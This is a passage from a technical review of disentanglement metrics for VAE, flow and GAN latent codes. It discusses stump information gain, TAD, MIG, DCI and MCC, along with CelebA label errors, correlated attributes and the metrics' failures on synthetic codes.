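The bottom row is a real example of a code that contains an attribute that no single coordinate tracks. The flow is invertible, so any attribute visible in the small photographs is also in the code, but no coordinate stood out as a detector of any attribute that TAD counts. With the penalty, the same architecture reached the highest score in the table.

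PCA scored higher than β-VAE and β-TCVAE, even though it can only add and subtract fixed patterns of pixels. A TAD of about 0.5 on small, centred faces is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything a linear method would miss.

Galperin and Köthe counted stable coordinates by pairing up the coordinates of two trained models and comparing the directions in which the two coordinates in each pair changed the same training images. A pair counts as stable if the squared cosine of the angle between the directions averages at least 0.5. Longer training raised the count from 121 to 154 with a penalty weight of 1.

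A recurring coordinate doesn't necessarily match a label. The flow with the best TAD had about a fifth as many stable coordinates as the flow that scored 0.72, and PCA had the most. Some recurring coordinates encode things that CelebA doesn't label, such as the direction of the eyes. Others may encode nothing of interest. When the researchers removed the layers that mix all the coordinates, about 1,830 coordinates passed the stability test, but most were single pixels.

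Stability in this sense is also stricter than a stump test needs, because a stump depends only on a coordinate's values. About six of FactorVAE's coordinates had nearly the same values in two runs, with squared correlations of at least 0.95, while its six best matches by direction had agreement scores of only 0.70 to 0.89. The six coordinates with nearly the same values would give almost the same gains in both runs, even if the decoder used them somewhat differently.

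### When a classifier can use every coordinate

StyleGAN's separability score resembles the stump test but measures something different. StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random codes into images and has no encoder. It first converts a random code $z$ of 512 numbers into a second code $w$ of the same length, then generates the image from $w$.

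Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained 40 classifiers on a high-resolution version of CelebA, one for each attribute. For each attribute they generated 200,000 faces, labelled them with the classifier, and discarded the half with the least confident labels. They then fitted a linear classifier that predicts the label from the full code. If $X_i$ is its prediction for attribute $i$, the score is

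$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i \mid X_i)\Big),$$

and lower is better. The conditional entropy is the same quantity that the stump test subtracts from $H(Y)$, except that a plane through all 512 dimensions replaces a threshold on one coordinate.

On a dataset of faces from Flickr, a traditional generator scored 10.78 and StyleGAN's second code scored 3.79. These scores correspond to averages of 0.086 and 0.048 bits of remaining uncertainty per attribute across the 40 attributes. Low values are expected for rare attributes, which have little entropy to begin with, so we can't tell what share of the uncertainty the plane removes without knowing the original entropies.

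A good score is evidence only that some direction in the code predicts the attribute. A stump on any one coordinate might still give almost no information about the attribute, as in the earlier example with the sum of ten coordinates.

Discarding uncertain faces also makes the task easier. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) fitted planes for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses in the latent space of an earlier GAN. All five were more than 95% accurate on 6,000 faces with confident labels, but accuracy on 480,000 random faces was reported only as at least 75%.

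*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2024) also uses every coordinate. For each of the 40 CelebA attributes, it fits lasso regressions to the codes of several kinds of model, including a VAE. The training data has equal numbers of faces with and without the attribute. It tests each regression on 200 held-out codes, so a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

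### Heart scans, with and without labels

*Attri-VAE* (Cetin, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) directly tests whether a model does better when training specifies which coordinate to use. The study trained VAEs with 64 coordinates on magnetic resonance images of the hearts of 70 people and tested them on 30 others. Some of the people had had a heart attack and some were healthy.

Attri-VAE reserves one coordinate for each chosen attribute, such as the thickness of the heart wall. During training it compares pairs of patients $A$ and $B$ and penalises

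$$\big|\tanh(\delta(z_A - z_B)) - \mathrm{sgn}(a_A - a_B)\big|,$$

where $a$ is the attribute, $z$ its reserved coordinate and $\delta$ a fixed scale. The penalty is small when the patient with the thicker wall also has the higher coordinate. The model also learns to classify patients as healthy or not. Without these two additions, it is a β-VAE.

The main measure comes from Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*. For each attribute, they pick the coordinate with the most information about it, fit a simple linear model that predicts the attribute from that coordinate alone, and add up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the true values in the test set. They then add these sums over all attributes to get the total. For a yes/no attribute, the sum can't be above zero. Cetin and colleagues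 report values with a maximum of 1, so their figures are on a different scale from the original.

On that scale, β-VAE scored between 0.02 and 0.19 on the seven shape and clinical attributes. Attri-VAE scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on six of them and 0.70 on tobacco use. A version with the ordering penalty but without the disease classifier scored between 0.74 and 0.94, so the ordering penalty accounts for most of the difference. MIG rose from 0.02 for β-VAE to 0.51 with the penalty alone and 0.60 with both the penalty and the classifier.

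Modularity was nearly the same for β-VAE (0.97) and Attri-VAE (0.98), which is possible because it doesn't depend on how much information the coordinates carry. β-VAE's best rank correlation with an attribute averaged 0.46. If Cetin and colleagues computed this correlation on the 30 test patients, it is what we would expect from noise, because the best of 64 unrelated coordinates would typically reach about 0.46 in a sample that small.

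Gender had the highest score, 0.98, but the decoded scans did not visibly change when the researchers varied the coordinates for gender, age or tobacco use. Labels can give an attribute its own coordinate even if changing that coordinate has little visible effect on the image.

### Which attributes get their own coordinate?

Of the CelebA attributes, bangs has the best evidence that a single coordinate tracks it. It had the largest gap in Do and Tran's FactorVAE, and in the disentangling models of Yeats and colleagues, changing the coordinate that best detected bangs visibly changed the fringe. Smiling comes second, with a gap about half as large. The evidence for both attributes comes mainly from models that penalise dependence between coordinates. In β-VAE and the adversarial autoencoder, both gaps were below 0.02.

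Evidence on Eyeglasses is mixed. FactorVAE's lead was small, and Higgins and colleagues found that β-VAE did not precisely isolate sunglasses. Galperin and Köthe identified an eyeglasses coordinate in their flows by eye. They also trained a flow on photographs whose pixels they had shuffled in one fixed order. After they undid the shuffle, the matching coordinate agreed with the original at 0.84 on their stability measure. This suggests that a model trained without labels can learn a separate coordinate for glasses, but it doesn't show how well a stump on that coordinate would separate the labelled photographs.

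Male is the clearest negative case. No model in Do and Tran's table had a gap above 0.01 for it, and TAD leaves it out because other attributes predict it too well. Yeats and colleagues did find coordinates that visibly changed gender, so several coordinates probably carry the information. Black Hair and Goatee also had small gaps in every model.

### Can we compare the numbers across papers?

RMIG and TAD are on different scales, so their values can't be compared directly. The rankings should be easier to compare, and three of the papers tested both FactorVAE and β-VAE on CelebA.

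| Paper | Measure | FactorVAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do and Tran | RMIG, average of the six attributes above | 0.066 | 0.017 |
| Yeats and colleagues | TAD, best setting | 0.285 | 0.351 |
| Galperin and Köthe | TAD | 0.72 | 0.46 |

FactorVAE wins in the first and third papers and loses in the second. Its TAD is 2.5 times as high in the third paper as in the second, although both use 32 coordinates and the same rules for counting attributes. Yeats and colleagues used convolutional networks on 64-by-64-pixel photographs. Galperin and Köthe used fully connected networks on much smaller photographs, and chose each VAE's settings to give as many stable coordinates as possible. Any of these choices could have changed the scores.

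The cut-off in TAD adds to the problem. If an attribute's best AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.76, its whole lead enters the sum. Yeats and colleagues found the same general trends with a cut-off of 0.70, but when the total is only about 0.5, a few attributes near the cut-off could still change a model's score noticeably.

A TAD value is therefore most informative when compared with those of other models in the same paper. PCA would make a good common reference, because it takes little compute to run on any set of photographs and has no random seed. In Galperin and Köthe's experiment, FactorVAE scored 0.20 higher than PCA and β-VAE scored 0.06 lower.

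## When do the labels themselves mislead the test?

All the CelebA results so far assume that the labels are correct and complete. Errors or gaps in the labels can make a coordinate seem to track an attribute it ignores, or seem to ignore one it tracks well.

### Correlated attributes

Suppose 60% of the faces in a collection are women, 80% of the women wear lipstick, and no man does. One coordinate encodes sex exactly and carries no other information. Lipstick appears on 48% of the faces, so its entropy is 0.999 bits. On the men's side of the threshold there is no uncertainty left, and on the women's side there are 0.722 bits. The coordinate's information gain about lipstick is therefore

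$$0.999 - (0.6 \times 0.722 + 0.4 \times 0) = 0.566 \text{ bits},$$

or 0.57 when normalised. That is almost twice the score of the better glasses stump in the earlier worked example, from a coordinate that can't tell a woman with lipstick from one without.

The correlation between being a man and wearing lipstick is −0.78 in the invented example, close to the −0.789 that Park and He (2026) measured across the whole of CelebA in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*. They also found correlations of 0.802 between Wearing Lipstick and Heavy Makeup, −0.667 between Heavy Makeup and Male, and 0.683 between Smiling and High Cheekbones.

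Because the High Cheekbones and Smiling labels often occur together, a coordinate that tracks smiling can be mistaken for one that tracks cheekbones. Lingenfelter (2021), in *Face Captioning Using Prominent Feature Recognition*, reports that 85.6% of the photographs labelled High Cheekbones are also labelled Smiling, compared with 48.2% of all photographs. By these figures, a coordinate that encoded Smiling perfectly would have a normalised gain of about 0.37 for High Cheekbones.

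The remedy is to measure what the coordinate adds once the other attribute is known. If $Y$ is the attribute, $S$ the side of the threshold and $C$ the attribute to control for, the conditional information gain is

$$IG(Y;S \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid S, C).$$

To compute it, we split the photographs into groups by $C$, find the gain within each group, and average the gains, weighted by group size. We normalise this average by dividing it by $H(Y \mid C)$. Searching for the threshold again is worthwhile, because the best cut for separating men from women may not be the best for separating women with lipstick from women without.

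The next table gives normalised gains for the sex coordinate and for a second one that encodes lipstick exactly.

| Coordinate | Lipstick | Lipstick, once sex is known | Sex | Sex, once lipstick is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes sex | 0.57 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Encodes lipstick | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |

The ordinary gains show that both coordinates are related to both attributes, while the conditional gains show which attribute each coordinate encodes. TAD drops attributes that another attribute predicts too well, so it avoids mistaking one for the other but leaves the dropped attributes untested.

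Controlling for one or two strongly correlated attributes at a time is more practical than controlling for every attribute at once. Splitting CelebA's 19,962 test photographs by ten attributes would make up to 1,024 groups, and chance would add some apparent gain in each. The total could reach about 0.04 bits, which is more than many real gains for rare attributes.

We can also compute the ordinary gain on a balanced sample, which has equal numbers of faces for every combination of the attributes. The lipstick example has no men with lipstick, so we can't balance it and would have to test on women only. If one man in twenty wore lipstick, 1,000 faces would include 20 such men, and a balanced sample would take 20 faces from each of the four combinations. Half of each sex would then wear lipstick, so the sex coordinate would give no information about lipstick. But the sample would have only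 80 faces, which raises the expected gain from chance from 0.0007 to 0.009 bits.

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, balanced the samples used to find attribute directions in a face generator's latent space. They generated a million faces, labelled them with a classifier, and selected 1,000 spread evenly over the combinations of glasses, gender, smile and age. In a random sample, most faces with glasses were older men and most without were young women. Moving along a glasses direction fitted to that sample changed the classifier's glasses score by 0.39, but also its gender score by 0.34 and its age score by 0.29. With the balanced sample, the changes were 0.32 for glasses and 0.07 for each of the other two. Some of the improvement may come from the method of calculating the direction, which they changed at the same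 time. When a combination ran out of faces, they either skipped it or reused the faces they had, and the results got worse only gradually.

Balancing a few attributes doesn't separate all the others. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, balanced Smiling and Male before fitting directions for other CelebA attributes. Moving along the Heavy Makeup direction still sometimes added or removed a beard or changed hair length.

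### Wrong and subjective labels

For some attributes, people disagree about the right label. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA faces. They agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed on 3 faces for Eyeglasses and 23 for Male, but on 141 for Smiling, 150 for Bangs and 377 for Attractive. For High Cheekbones they disagreed on 512, about as many as if each had chosen labels by coin toss.

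Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of photographs in CelebA that show the same face twice, and the High Cheekbones labels differed in only 343 of them, or 7%. The labelling company may therefore have applied some consistent rule, though not necessarily one about cheekbones. Lingenfelter trained a network on the labels and averaged the 200 faces that it rated highest for High Cheekbones, and the network seemed to have learned to recognise smiling. A latent coordinate could therefore track this label well and still not justify the name "cheekbone coordinate".

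Estimates of how many CelebA labels are wrong depend on how strictly people check.

- Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *MAAD-Face*, had three people check 50 "yes" and 50 "no" photographs for each attribute, and 85% of the labels matched their judgments.
- *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports errors in 15 of 100 randomly chosen photographs, which would mean about 30,000 in the whole dataset.
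- *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the photographs have one or more wrong labels. Lingenfelter's thesis gives a similar figure, 34.3%, for just seven attributes with fairly clear definitions, such as Eyeglasses and Wearing Hat.
- Lingenfelter also found that 6.8% of photographs have labels that contradict each other, such as Straight Hair and Wavy Hair.

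Wrong labels limit how well even a perfect coordinate can score. Let $T$ be the true attribute and $Y$ the recorded label. If the errors are random once we know $T$, no coordinate can have a gain above

$$I(Y;T) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T).$$

If half the faces have an attribute and its labels are wrong with probability $e$ in both directions, the limit on information gain is $1 - H(e)$ bits, where $H(e)$ is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability $e$. The limit is 0.71 bits with 5% errors, 0.53 with 10%, and 0.28 with 20%.

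CelebA's error rates usually differ between positive and negative labels. For each of the 12 attributes that people can label consistently, Wu and colleagues checked at least 500 photographs labelled positive and at least 500 labelled negative. The last column of the next table shows the highest normalised gain possible if the errors were random, calculated from their error rates and the share of positive labels that Lingenfelter reports.

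| Attribute | "Yes" labels that are wrong | "No" labels that are wrong | Highest normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.88 |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 0.54 |
| No Beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 0.41 |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 0.40 |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 0.25 |

A normalised gain of 0.20 would therefore be close to the best possible for a goatee coordinate but poor for an Eyeglasses coordinate.

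Many of the errors aren't random. Wu and colleagues' error rates imply that a network that judged every mouth correctly would agree with about 88% of the original Mouth Slightly Open labels. The networks they trained on those labels agreed with 94% of the original test labels but only 85% to 86% of the corrected ones, so the networks had learned to reproduce some of the mistakes. Lingenfelter noticed that wide-open mouths consistently have the label, while slightly open ones often don't. A stump on a coordinate for mouth opening could therefore exceed the limit in the table by moving its threshold towards wider mouths.

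Systematic labelling errors can also raise the score of the wrong coordinate. Lingenfelter checked 400 photographs labelled Wearing Necktie and found that 56 showed no tie. All 56 were of men, most of them in a collared shirt and coat. A coordinate that tracks formal clothing would match the necktie label on these photographs and so score higher as a necktie coordinate.

Wrong labels also weaken the correction for correlated attributes. If 5% of the sex labels in the lipstick example were wrong at random, the coordinate for true sex would still have a conditional gain of 0.15 bits about lipstick, even though it contains no information about lipstick beyond true sex. A small conditional gain is therefore weak evidence that a coordinate contains information beyond the control attribute when the control label is unreliable.

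The most direct remedy is to relabel some of the test photographs. A stump has only one threshold to fit, so a thousand carefully checked faces are enough to test a common attribute. Wu and colleagues have published corrected labels for Mouth Slightly Open. MAAD-Face, a larger collection of labelled faces, leaves about a fifth of its labels undefined because its labelling classifier had low confidence in them. Of the labels that people checked, 91% were correct. But the classifier was trained on CelebA and one other dataset, so it may have reproduced their systematic errors.

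If relabelling isn't possible, a network trained on the same labels is a useful reference for the coordinate's score. The precision and recall that Lingenfelter reports for one such network give its yes/no answers a normalised gain of 0.92 for Eyeglasses, 0.65 for Smiling and only 0.10 for Oval Face. An unsupervised coordinate that scored 0.08 for Oval Face would therefore capture most of the label information that a network trained on the labels could capture.

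### Rare attributes

CelebA's attributes range from Bald, which applies to about 2% of photographs, to No Beard, which applies to about 85%. Lingenfelter calculates that always giving the more common answer for each attribute would be right 79.9% of the time, averaged over the 40 attributes.

The next table shows the effect of changing only how common the attribute is. The coordinate's values form two bell curves, one for faces with the attribute and one for faces without it. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for faces with the attribute is centred 2 units higher. The gains and the last column use the threshold with the highest gain, while the accuracy column uses the most accurate threshold.

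| Share with the attribute | AUROC | Gain in bits | Normalised gain | Best accuracy (always "no") | Flagged faces that have the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.369 | 0.37 | 84% (50%) | 84% |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.149 | 0.32 | 93% (90%) | 49% |
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 98.2% (98%) | 18% |

As with the glasses stump earlier, normalising corrects for most, but not all, of the fall in raw gain, and the advantage in accuracy over always answering "no" nearly disappears. AUROC stays at 0.92 even though, at 2%, more than four out of five flagged faces don't have the attribute.

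Balanced accuracy has the same problem. Lingenfelter and Hand, in *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, trained a network that gave extra weight to the rarer answer for each attribute. It reached a balanced accuracy of 88.4%, close to the best published result, but an average precision of only 58.6%. They recommend F1 instead, which doesn't count faces correctly marked as lacking the attribute, though F1 also falls as an attribute gets rarer.

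To compare attributes fairly, we can draw a separate test sample for each of the 40, half with the attribute and half without. The samples must be separate because balancing one attribute changes how common the others are. A report should give both the gain on the balanced sample, which measures how well the coordinate separates the two groups, and the gain on the original photographs, which measures how much the coordinate reduces uncertainty about the attribute in that population.

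Label errors also matter more when an attribute is rare. Only 0.4% of the CelebA faces labelled "not bald" are actually bald, but so many faces have that label that the mislabelled ones make up about a quarter of all the bald faces. Checking only the photographs labelled Bald would miss them.

### Properties without a label

CelebA's 40 attributes leave out much of what varies between photographs, including background colour, the direction of the light and the angle of the head. *Attention IoU* (2025) also mentions hair length and the amount of visible hair, which earlier studies had identified as unlabelled sources of bias in the dataset.

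Encoding such properties helps a VAE reconstruct images, since a change of background colour affects far more pixels than a pair of glasses does. If $z_4$ encoded only background brightness, it could have almost no gain for any of the 40 attributes, even though its meaning would be obvious from a traversal. A low score therefore shows only that the coordinate doesn't match the labels on the list. The eye-direction coordinate in Galperin and Köthe's flows is a real example.

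A coordinate can also score high on a label because it tracks a correlated attribute that has no label. For example, a coordinate for hair length would predict Male, but without a measurement of hair length, we couldn't use conditional information gain to check whether hair length explains the score.

Yes-or-no labels lose detail even about the attributes they cover. Denton and colleagues point out that almost all of CelebA's attributes are matters of degree, except for wearing earrings, a hat, a necklace or a necktie. Lingenfelter used a network to estimate the age of every face and found that a cutoff at 33.6 years reproduced the Young label well, with an F1 of 0.90. A coordinate that encoded exact age would therefore get the same stump score for Young as one that only separated faces below that cutoff from the rest.

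When annotators don't share a cutoff, a precise coordinate can score badly. Lingenfelter measured the size of facial features in about 85,000 frontal photographs. Lips covered 343 pixels on average in faces labelled Big Lips and 294 in the others, with a standard deviation of about 74 in both groups. If the sizes roughly follow bell curves, a coordinate that measured lip size perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.68 for Big Lips. The same calculation gives 0.67 for nose size and Big Nose. Both are below 0.75, the minimum AUROC for an attribute to count as captured under TAD.

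Graded labels would solve this only if they were accurate. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection, has continuous attribute scores, but they come from a classifier's confidence. Terhörst and colleagues had people check the labels these scores imply and found that only 72% were correct, compared with 85% for CelebA.

Many properties that CelebA doesn't label are better measured directly from the image. A short program can compute the average brightness of the background. CelebA records the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth corners, which give a rough head angle. Lingenfelter ran an existing pose-estimation network on every photograph. An extension of CelebA marks the outlines of facial parts in 30,000 high-resolution images. With continuous measurements like these, binned mutual information needs no cutoff for "big" or "bright".

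If no available measurement matches a coordinate, a person can look at the photographs with its highest and lowest values and suggest what it encodes. People can find patterns in almost any set of pictures, so the suggestion needs to be tested. Other people, who don't know the coordinate's values, can label a new set of photographs for the suggested property. The stump test can use those labels.

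## When do disentanglement scores give the wrong verdict?

Even with perfect labels, a badly mixed code can score high or a clean one low. Such errors are hard to spot in a trained model because nobody knows exactly how its coordinates relate to the factors, so a low MIG could reflect a flaw in the model or in the metric. Some researchers therefore test the scores without training a model. They draw the factors at random, compute a code from them with a formula, and check whether the score fits the known relationship between the two.

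### Codes built from a formula

In 2019, *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* used such codes to test five scores. One code mixes three independent factors $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with a standard normal distribution:

$$z_1 = 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.5c, \quad z_2 = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.5c, \quad z_3 = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.6c.$$

$a$ and $c$ contribute equally to the variance of $z_1$, yet the code gets a perfect FactorVAE score. SAP erred in the other direction, giving too low a score to a code in which each coordinate was the fifteenth power of one factor. The code determined every factor, but SAP was only 0.32 because a straight line fits such a steep curve badly. A stump would lose no accuracy here, because the fifteenth power preserves the order of the values.

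Only MIG gave a high score to every code with the desired property and a low score to every code without it, as the paper required. That result holds only for the property MIG measures, which is one coordinate per factor. *Measuring Disentanglement* reports a MIG of 0 and a DCI disentanglement of 1 for a code that stores each angle as a sine and a cosine. Both scores are reasonable because the code uses two coordinates for each angle but never combines two angles in one coordinate.

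The same review tested codes in which a flaw was gradually increased. When each factor was blended with its neighbour, the β-VAE score stayed perfect even if the two were mixed equally. The researchers also trained 36 β-VAEs on each of two image datasets and ranked them by each score. Many of the rankings agreed only weakly and some ran in opposite directions, so two people tuning the same model with different scores would have chosen different settings. In an extreme case from *Enriching Disentanglement*, an artificial encoder labelled "misalignment" gets 1.00 on the β-VAE score, MIG and all three DCI scores, but 0.00 on the FactorVAE score.

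*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach more systematically, varying both the relationships between the factors and the formula for the code. Most of its tests use 1,000 samples of five factors and average the results over five random seeds. The tests don't involve training an encoder, so any error comes from the score.

They concentrate on three scores. One is DCI disentanglement. Another is $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that a regression on all the coordinates explains. The third is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which works as follows:

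1. Compute the correlation between every coordinate and every factor, ignoring the sign.
2. Match each factor to a different coordinate so that the matched correlations add up to the highest possible total.
3. Average the matched correlations.

MCC is the usual score in research on identifiability, which studies when a model is guaranteed to recover the true factors. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 used MCC, nine used $R^2$ and two used DCI.

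The tests leave out encoders that add noise and factors with only a few values. A VAE trained on CelebA involves both noisy codes and yes/no attributes, so the numbers below don't directly apply to it, although the causes of the errors mostly do.

### Correlated factors

In this test, every pair of factors has the same correlation $\rho$. One code keeps the factors separate and another mixes them with fixed weights. A score that measures only the code should not change with $\rho$, but the MCC of the mixed code rose as high as 0.97, almost the same as that of the separated code.

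A small example shows why. Take two factors with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, and let both coordinates equal their sum. The code then contains one number twice, and nobody could separate the factors from it. Yet each coordinate's correlation with each factor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}},$$

so MCC is 0.71 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.95 when $\rho = 0.8$. The formula uses only variances and correlations, so it also works for yes/no attributes. In CelebA, where Wearing Lipstick and Heavy Makeup are correlated about this strongly, a coordinate that simply added the two labels, after scaling them to equal variance, would have a correlation of 0.95 with each.

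MIG made the opposite error, giving a low score to a code with one perfect coordinate per factor. Its score for this code fell from about 0.8 with uncorrelated factors to about 0.2 at $\rho = 0.99$. When factors are strongly correlated, the coordinate for one also predicts the others, so the gap between the best and second-best coordinates shrinks. A newer score, T-MEX, stayed near 1 for the same code. T-MEX uses tests of conditional independence and resembles the conditional information gain in the lipstick example.

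DCI disentanglement fell to nearly zero for almost any linear mixture. That score is correct for a claim about a single coordinate, but Joshi and colleagues count it as a false negative because the mixture preserves all the information and a linear map could undo it.

$R^2$ is recommended for correlated factors because the correlation doesn't affect it. But $R^2$ is near 1 for both the clean code and the mixed code, so it doesn't help determine whether $z_7$ tracks glasses.

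### Dropped factors

Joshi and colleagues took ten independent factors and built codes that kept some of them perfectly and left out the rest. MCC was 1.0 even when the code kept only one factor, because it averages only over matched pairs and the other nine factors had no match. $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, to about 0.1 for a single factor.

Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement ignores dropped factors, because no coordinate has any importance for predicting them and so they drop out of the weighted average. But their plots show it declining steadily as factors disappear. The difference may come from how the importances are scaled. Common decision-tree software makes the importances for each factor add up to 1, even when the predictor has learned almost nothing. If only one coordinate is left, it then has an importance of 1 for all ten factors, and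 disentanglement is 0. Without the scaling, the same latent code scores 1.

A code can drop a factor without losing information if the factors it keeps determine the missing one. $R^2$ and DCI disentanglement both correctly stayed near 1 when the missing factor was the cube of a kept one, but both fell when it depended on two kept factors together, even though no information was lost. For example, a code that contains the current and resistance in a circuit also determines the voltage, which is their product. None of the scores tested accounted for this kind of redundancy.

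Factors that the code fails to capture matter when judging a whole model, but not a single coordinate. For example, $z_7$ can be an excellent detector of glasses even if the code doesn't capture hair colour.

Factors can also be missing from the labels instead of the code. *Measuring Disentanglement* took a perfect code for eight factors and scored it on progressively fewer of them. The modularity score and MIG-sup fell although the code hadn't changed. A coordinate for an unlabelled factor has almost no information about the labelled ones, so a plain average over coordinates counts it as badly mixed. CelebA leaves many properties unlabelled, so these scores can make a model trained on it look worse than it is. DCI largely avoids the problem by giving such coordinates little weight.

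### More coordinates than factors

In a test with 20 factors, all the main scores still separated mixed codes from clean ones when there were twice as many coordinates as factors. With many more coordinates per factor, however, DCI disentanglement can be misleadingly high. Joshi and colleagues built codes in which every coordinate was a weighted sum of all five factors. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though every coordinate was still a mixture.

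Part of this rise probably reflects a real difference between the codes. Suppose each coordinate combines five independent factors with random weights. The best of five such coordinates typically has a correlation of about 0.69 with a given factor, and the best of fifty about 0.90. A predictor can rely mainly on that one coordinate, so the importances become more concentrated. The coordinate would also do well in a stump test on new images, because its correlation with the factor is real. But this correlation arises without training, since a large enough set of random mixtures will usually include one close to the factor. A good detector among thousands of latents is therefore weaker evidence of learned separation than one among ten.

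MCC has the opposite problem when a code splits one factor across several coordinates. It was about 0.85 for codes that stored each factor as a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 for codes that used ten coordinates per factor, each active in only one part of the factor's range. The factors were fully recoverable in both cases, and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.

Adding coordinates left every score unchanged only when they were scaled copies of existing ones. $R^2$ fell sharply for a code containing curved versions of the factors and some nonlinear mixtures, although the paper's abstract describes $R^2$ as robust to extra coordinates.

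### Pure noise

Joshi and colleagues then tested a "null encoder", which replaces the code with random numbers unrelated to the factors. $R^2$ stayed near zero because they computed it on held-out data, but MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples and one coordinate per factor.

The cause is the choice of the best match. In a sample of $n$ cases, the correlation between two unrelated variables is rarely exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For each factor, the matching can choose among up to $m$ coordinates, and the largest of $m$ such accidental correlations is about

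$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

The figure of 0.83 needs some caution. The paper lists it next to 0.48, a value from this formula that implies ten coordinates and twenty samples. With these, the best of ten noise coordinates would typically have a correlation of only about 0.42 with a factor, and MCC can't exceed the average of these best correlations. A score of 0.83 would be plausible if the correlations came from four samples, a fifth of the data, which is the share the study held out to test its trained predictors. The paper doesn't describe computing MCC on held-out samples, so this explanation is a guess.

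The recommended safety limit is also cruder than the formula, because it depends only on the ratio of coordinates to samples, and the number of samples matters much more. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one coordinate for every ten samples. Ten coordinates with twenty samples have the same ratio as a thousand with two thousand, but the formula gives 0.48 for the first and 0.08 for the second. It gives only 0.13 for 64 coordinates and 500 samples, one of the paper's examples of an unsafe ratio.

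DCI disentanglement rose only moderately on noise in these tests. *Measuring Disentanglement* reports a worse result for the lasso version, which scored above 0.3 on pure noise with 20,000 samples. DCI depends on the relative sizes of the importances, so a few tiny accidental weights can look like a clear pattern. The informativeness score would reveal the problem, because the predictor does no better than guessing on noise.

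### What the noise result implies for the best of many stumps

None of these studies tested stumps, but the same argument should apply to a stump test that reports the best of $m$ coordinates. For a weak association with correlation $r$, the information gain is about $r^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits. Substituting the largest correlation expected from noise gives

$$\text{best gain from noise} \approx \frac{\log_2 m}{n} \text{ bits}.$$

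Doubling the number of coordinates therefore adds about $1/n$ bits, assuming the coordinates are independent and each has one fixed threshold. Searching for the best threshold raises the figure further.

| Unrelated coordinates | Labelled images | Best gain from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.003 bits |
| 8,192 | 1,000 | 0.013 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 0.03 bits |
| 8,192 | 100 | 0.13 bits |

The 0.13 bits in the bottom row is more than a coordinate would gain on a balanced attribute if it only just met TAD's requirement of an AUROC of 0.75. A researcher with a large sparse autoencoder and a hundred labelled images could therefore easily mistake noise for a convincing detector. With ten coordinates and CelebA's 19,962 test photographs, the formula gives 0.0002 bits, or 0.003 if we count the roughly one thousand people in them instead of the photographs. Noise is therefore a minor concern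 for a small VAE tested on all of CelebA, and correlated attributes are a much bigger one.

Using separate images to choose the coordinate and to measure its gain removes the dependence on $m$.

### When a high β empties the code

A score can also fall because the code has stopped carrying information. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, analysed this in a β-VAE simple enough to solve exactly. The data are Gaussian, the encoder multiplies each input by a matrix $B$ and adds noise, and the decoder is also linear. If we solve the conditions for an optimum by repeated updates, $B$ after $k$ updates contains the factor $\beta^{-k}$, so it shrinks to zero for any $\beta$ above 1. The mutual information between every coordinate and every factor then goes to zero. MIG and SAP do too, because they are differences between quantities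 that all go to zero.

The threshold is exactly 1 because the decoder in this model learns its own noise distribution, including the correlations between pixels, so it can describe Gaussian data perfectly well without a code. Each bit in the code lowers the reconstruction term by one bit and raises the KL term by at least $\beta$ bits. Once $\beta$ exceeds 1, an empty code gives the lowest loss.

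Decoders for real images usually treat the pixels as independent once the code is known. One bit about an object's position then helps to predict many pixels and can reduce the reconstruction loss by far more than one bit, so useful coordinates can remain informative when $\beta$ is well above 1. Vu and colleagues trained convolutional β-VAEs with 15 coordinates on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, using $\beta$ from 1 to 256 and ten seeds. MIG and SAP peaked at intermediate values of $\beta$ and then declined more gradually than in the linear model, which fits this account. The decline was most pronounced on MPI3D, the photographs of a robot arm.

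A low MIG at high $\beta$ is therefore not evidence that the code mixes the factors. Reporting the informativeness of the whole code alongside MIG would show whether the code instead contains little information about them.

A stump test on the encoder's means could lead to the opposite mistake, because shrinking $B$ doesn't change the order of the means. This is another reason to discard coordinates whose means barely vary.

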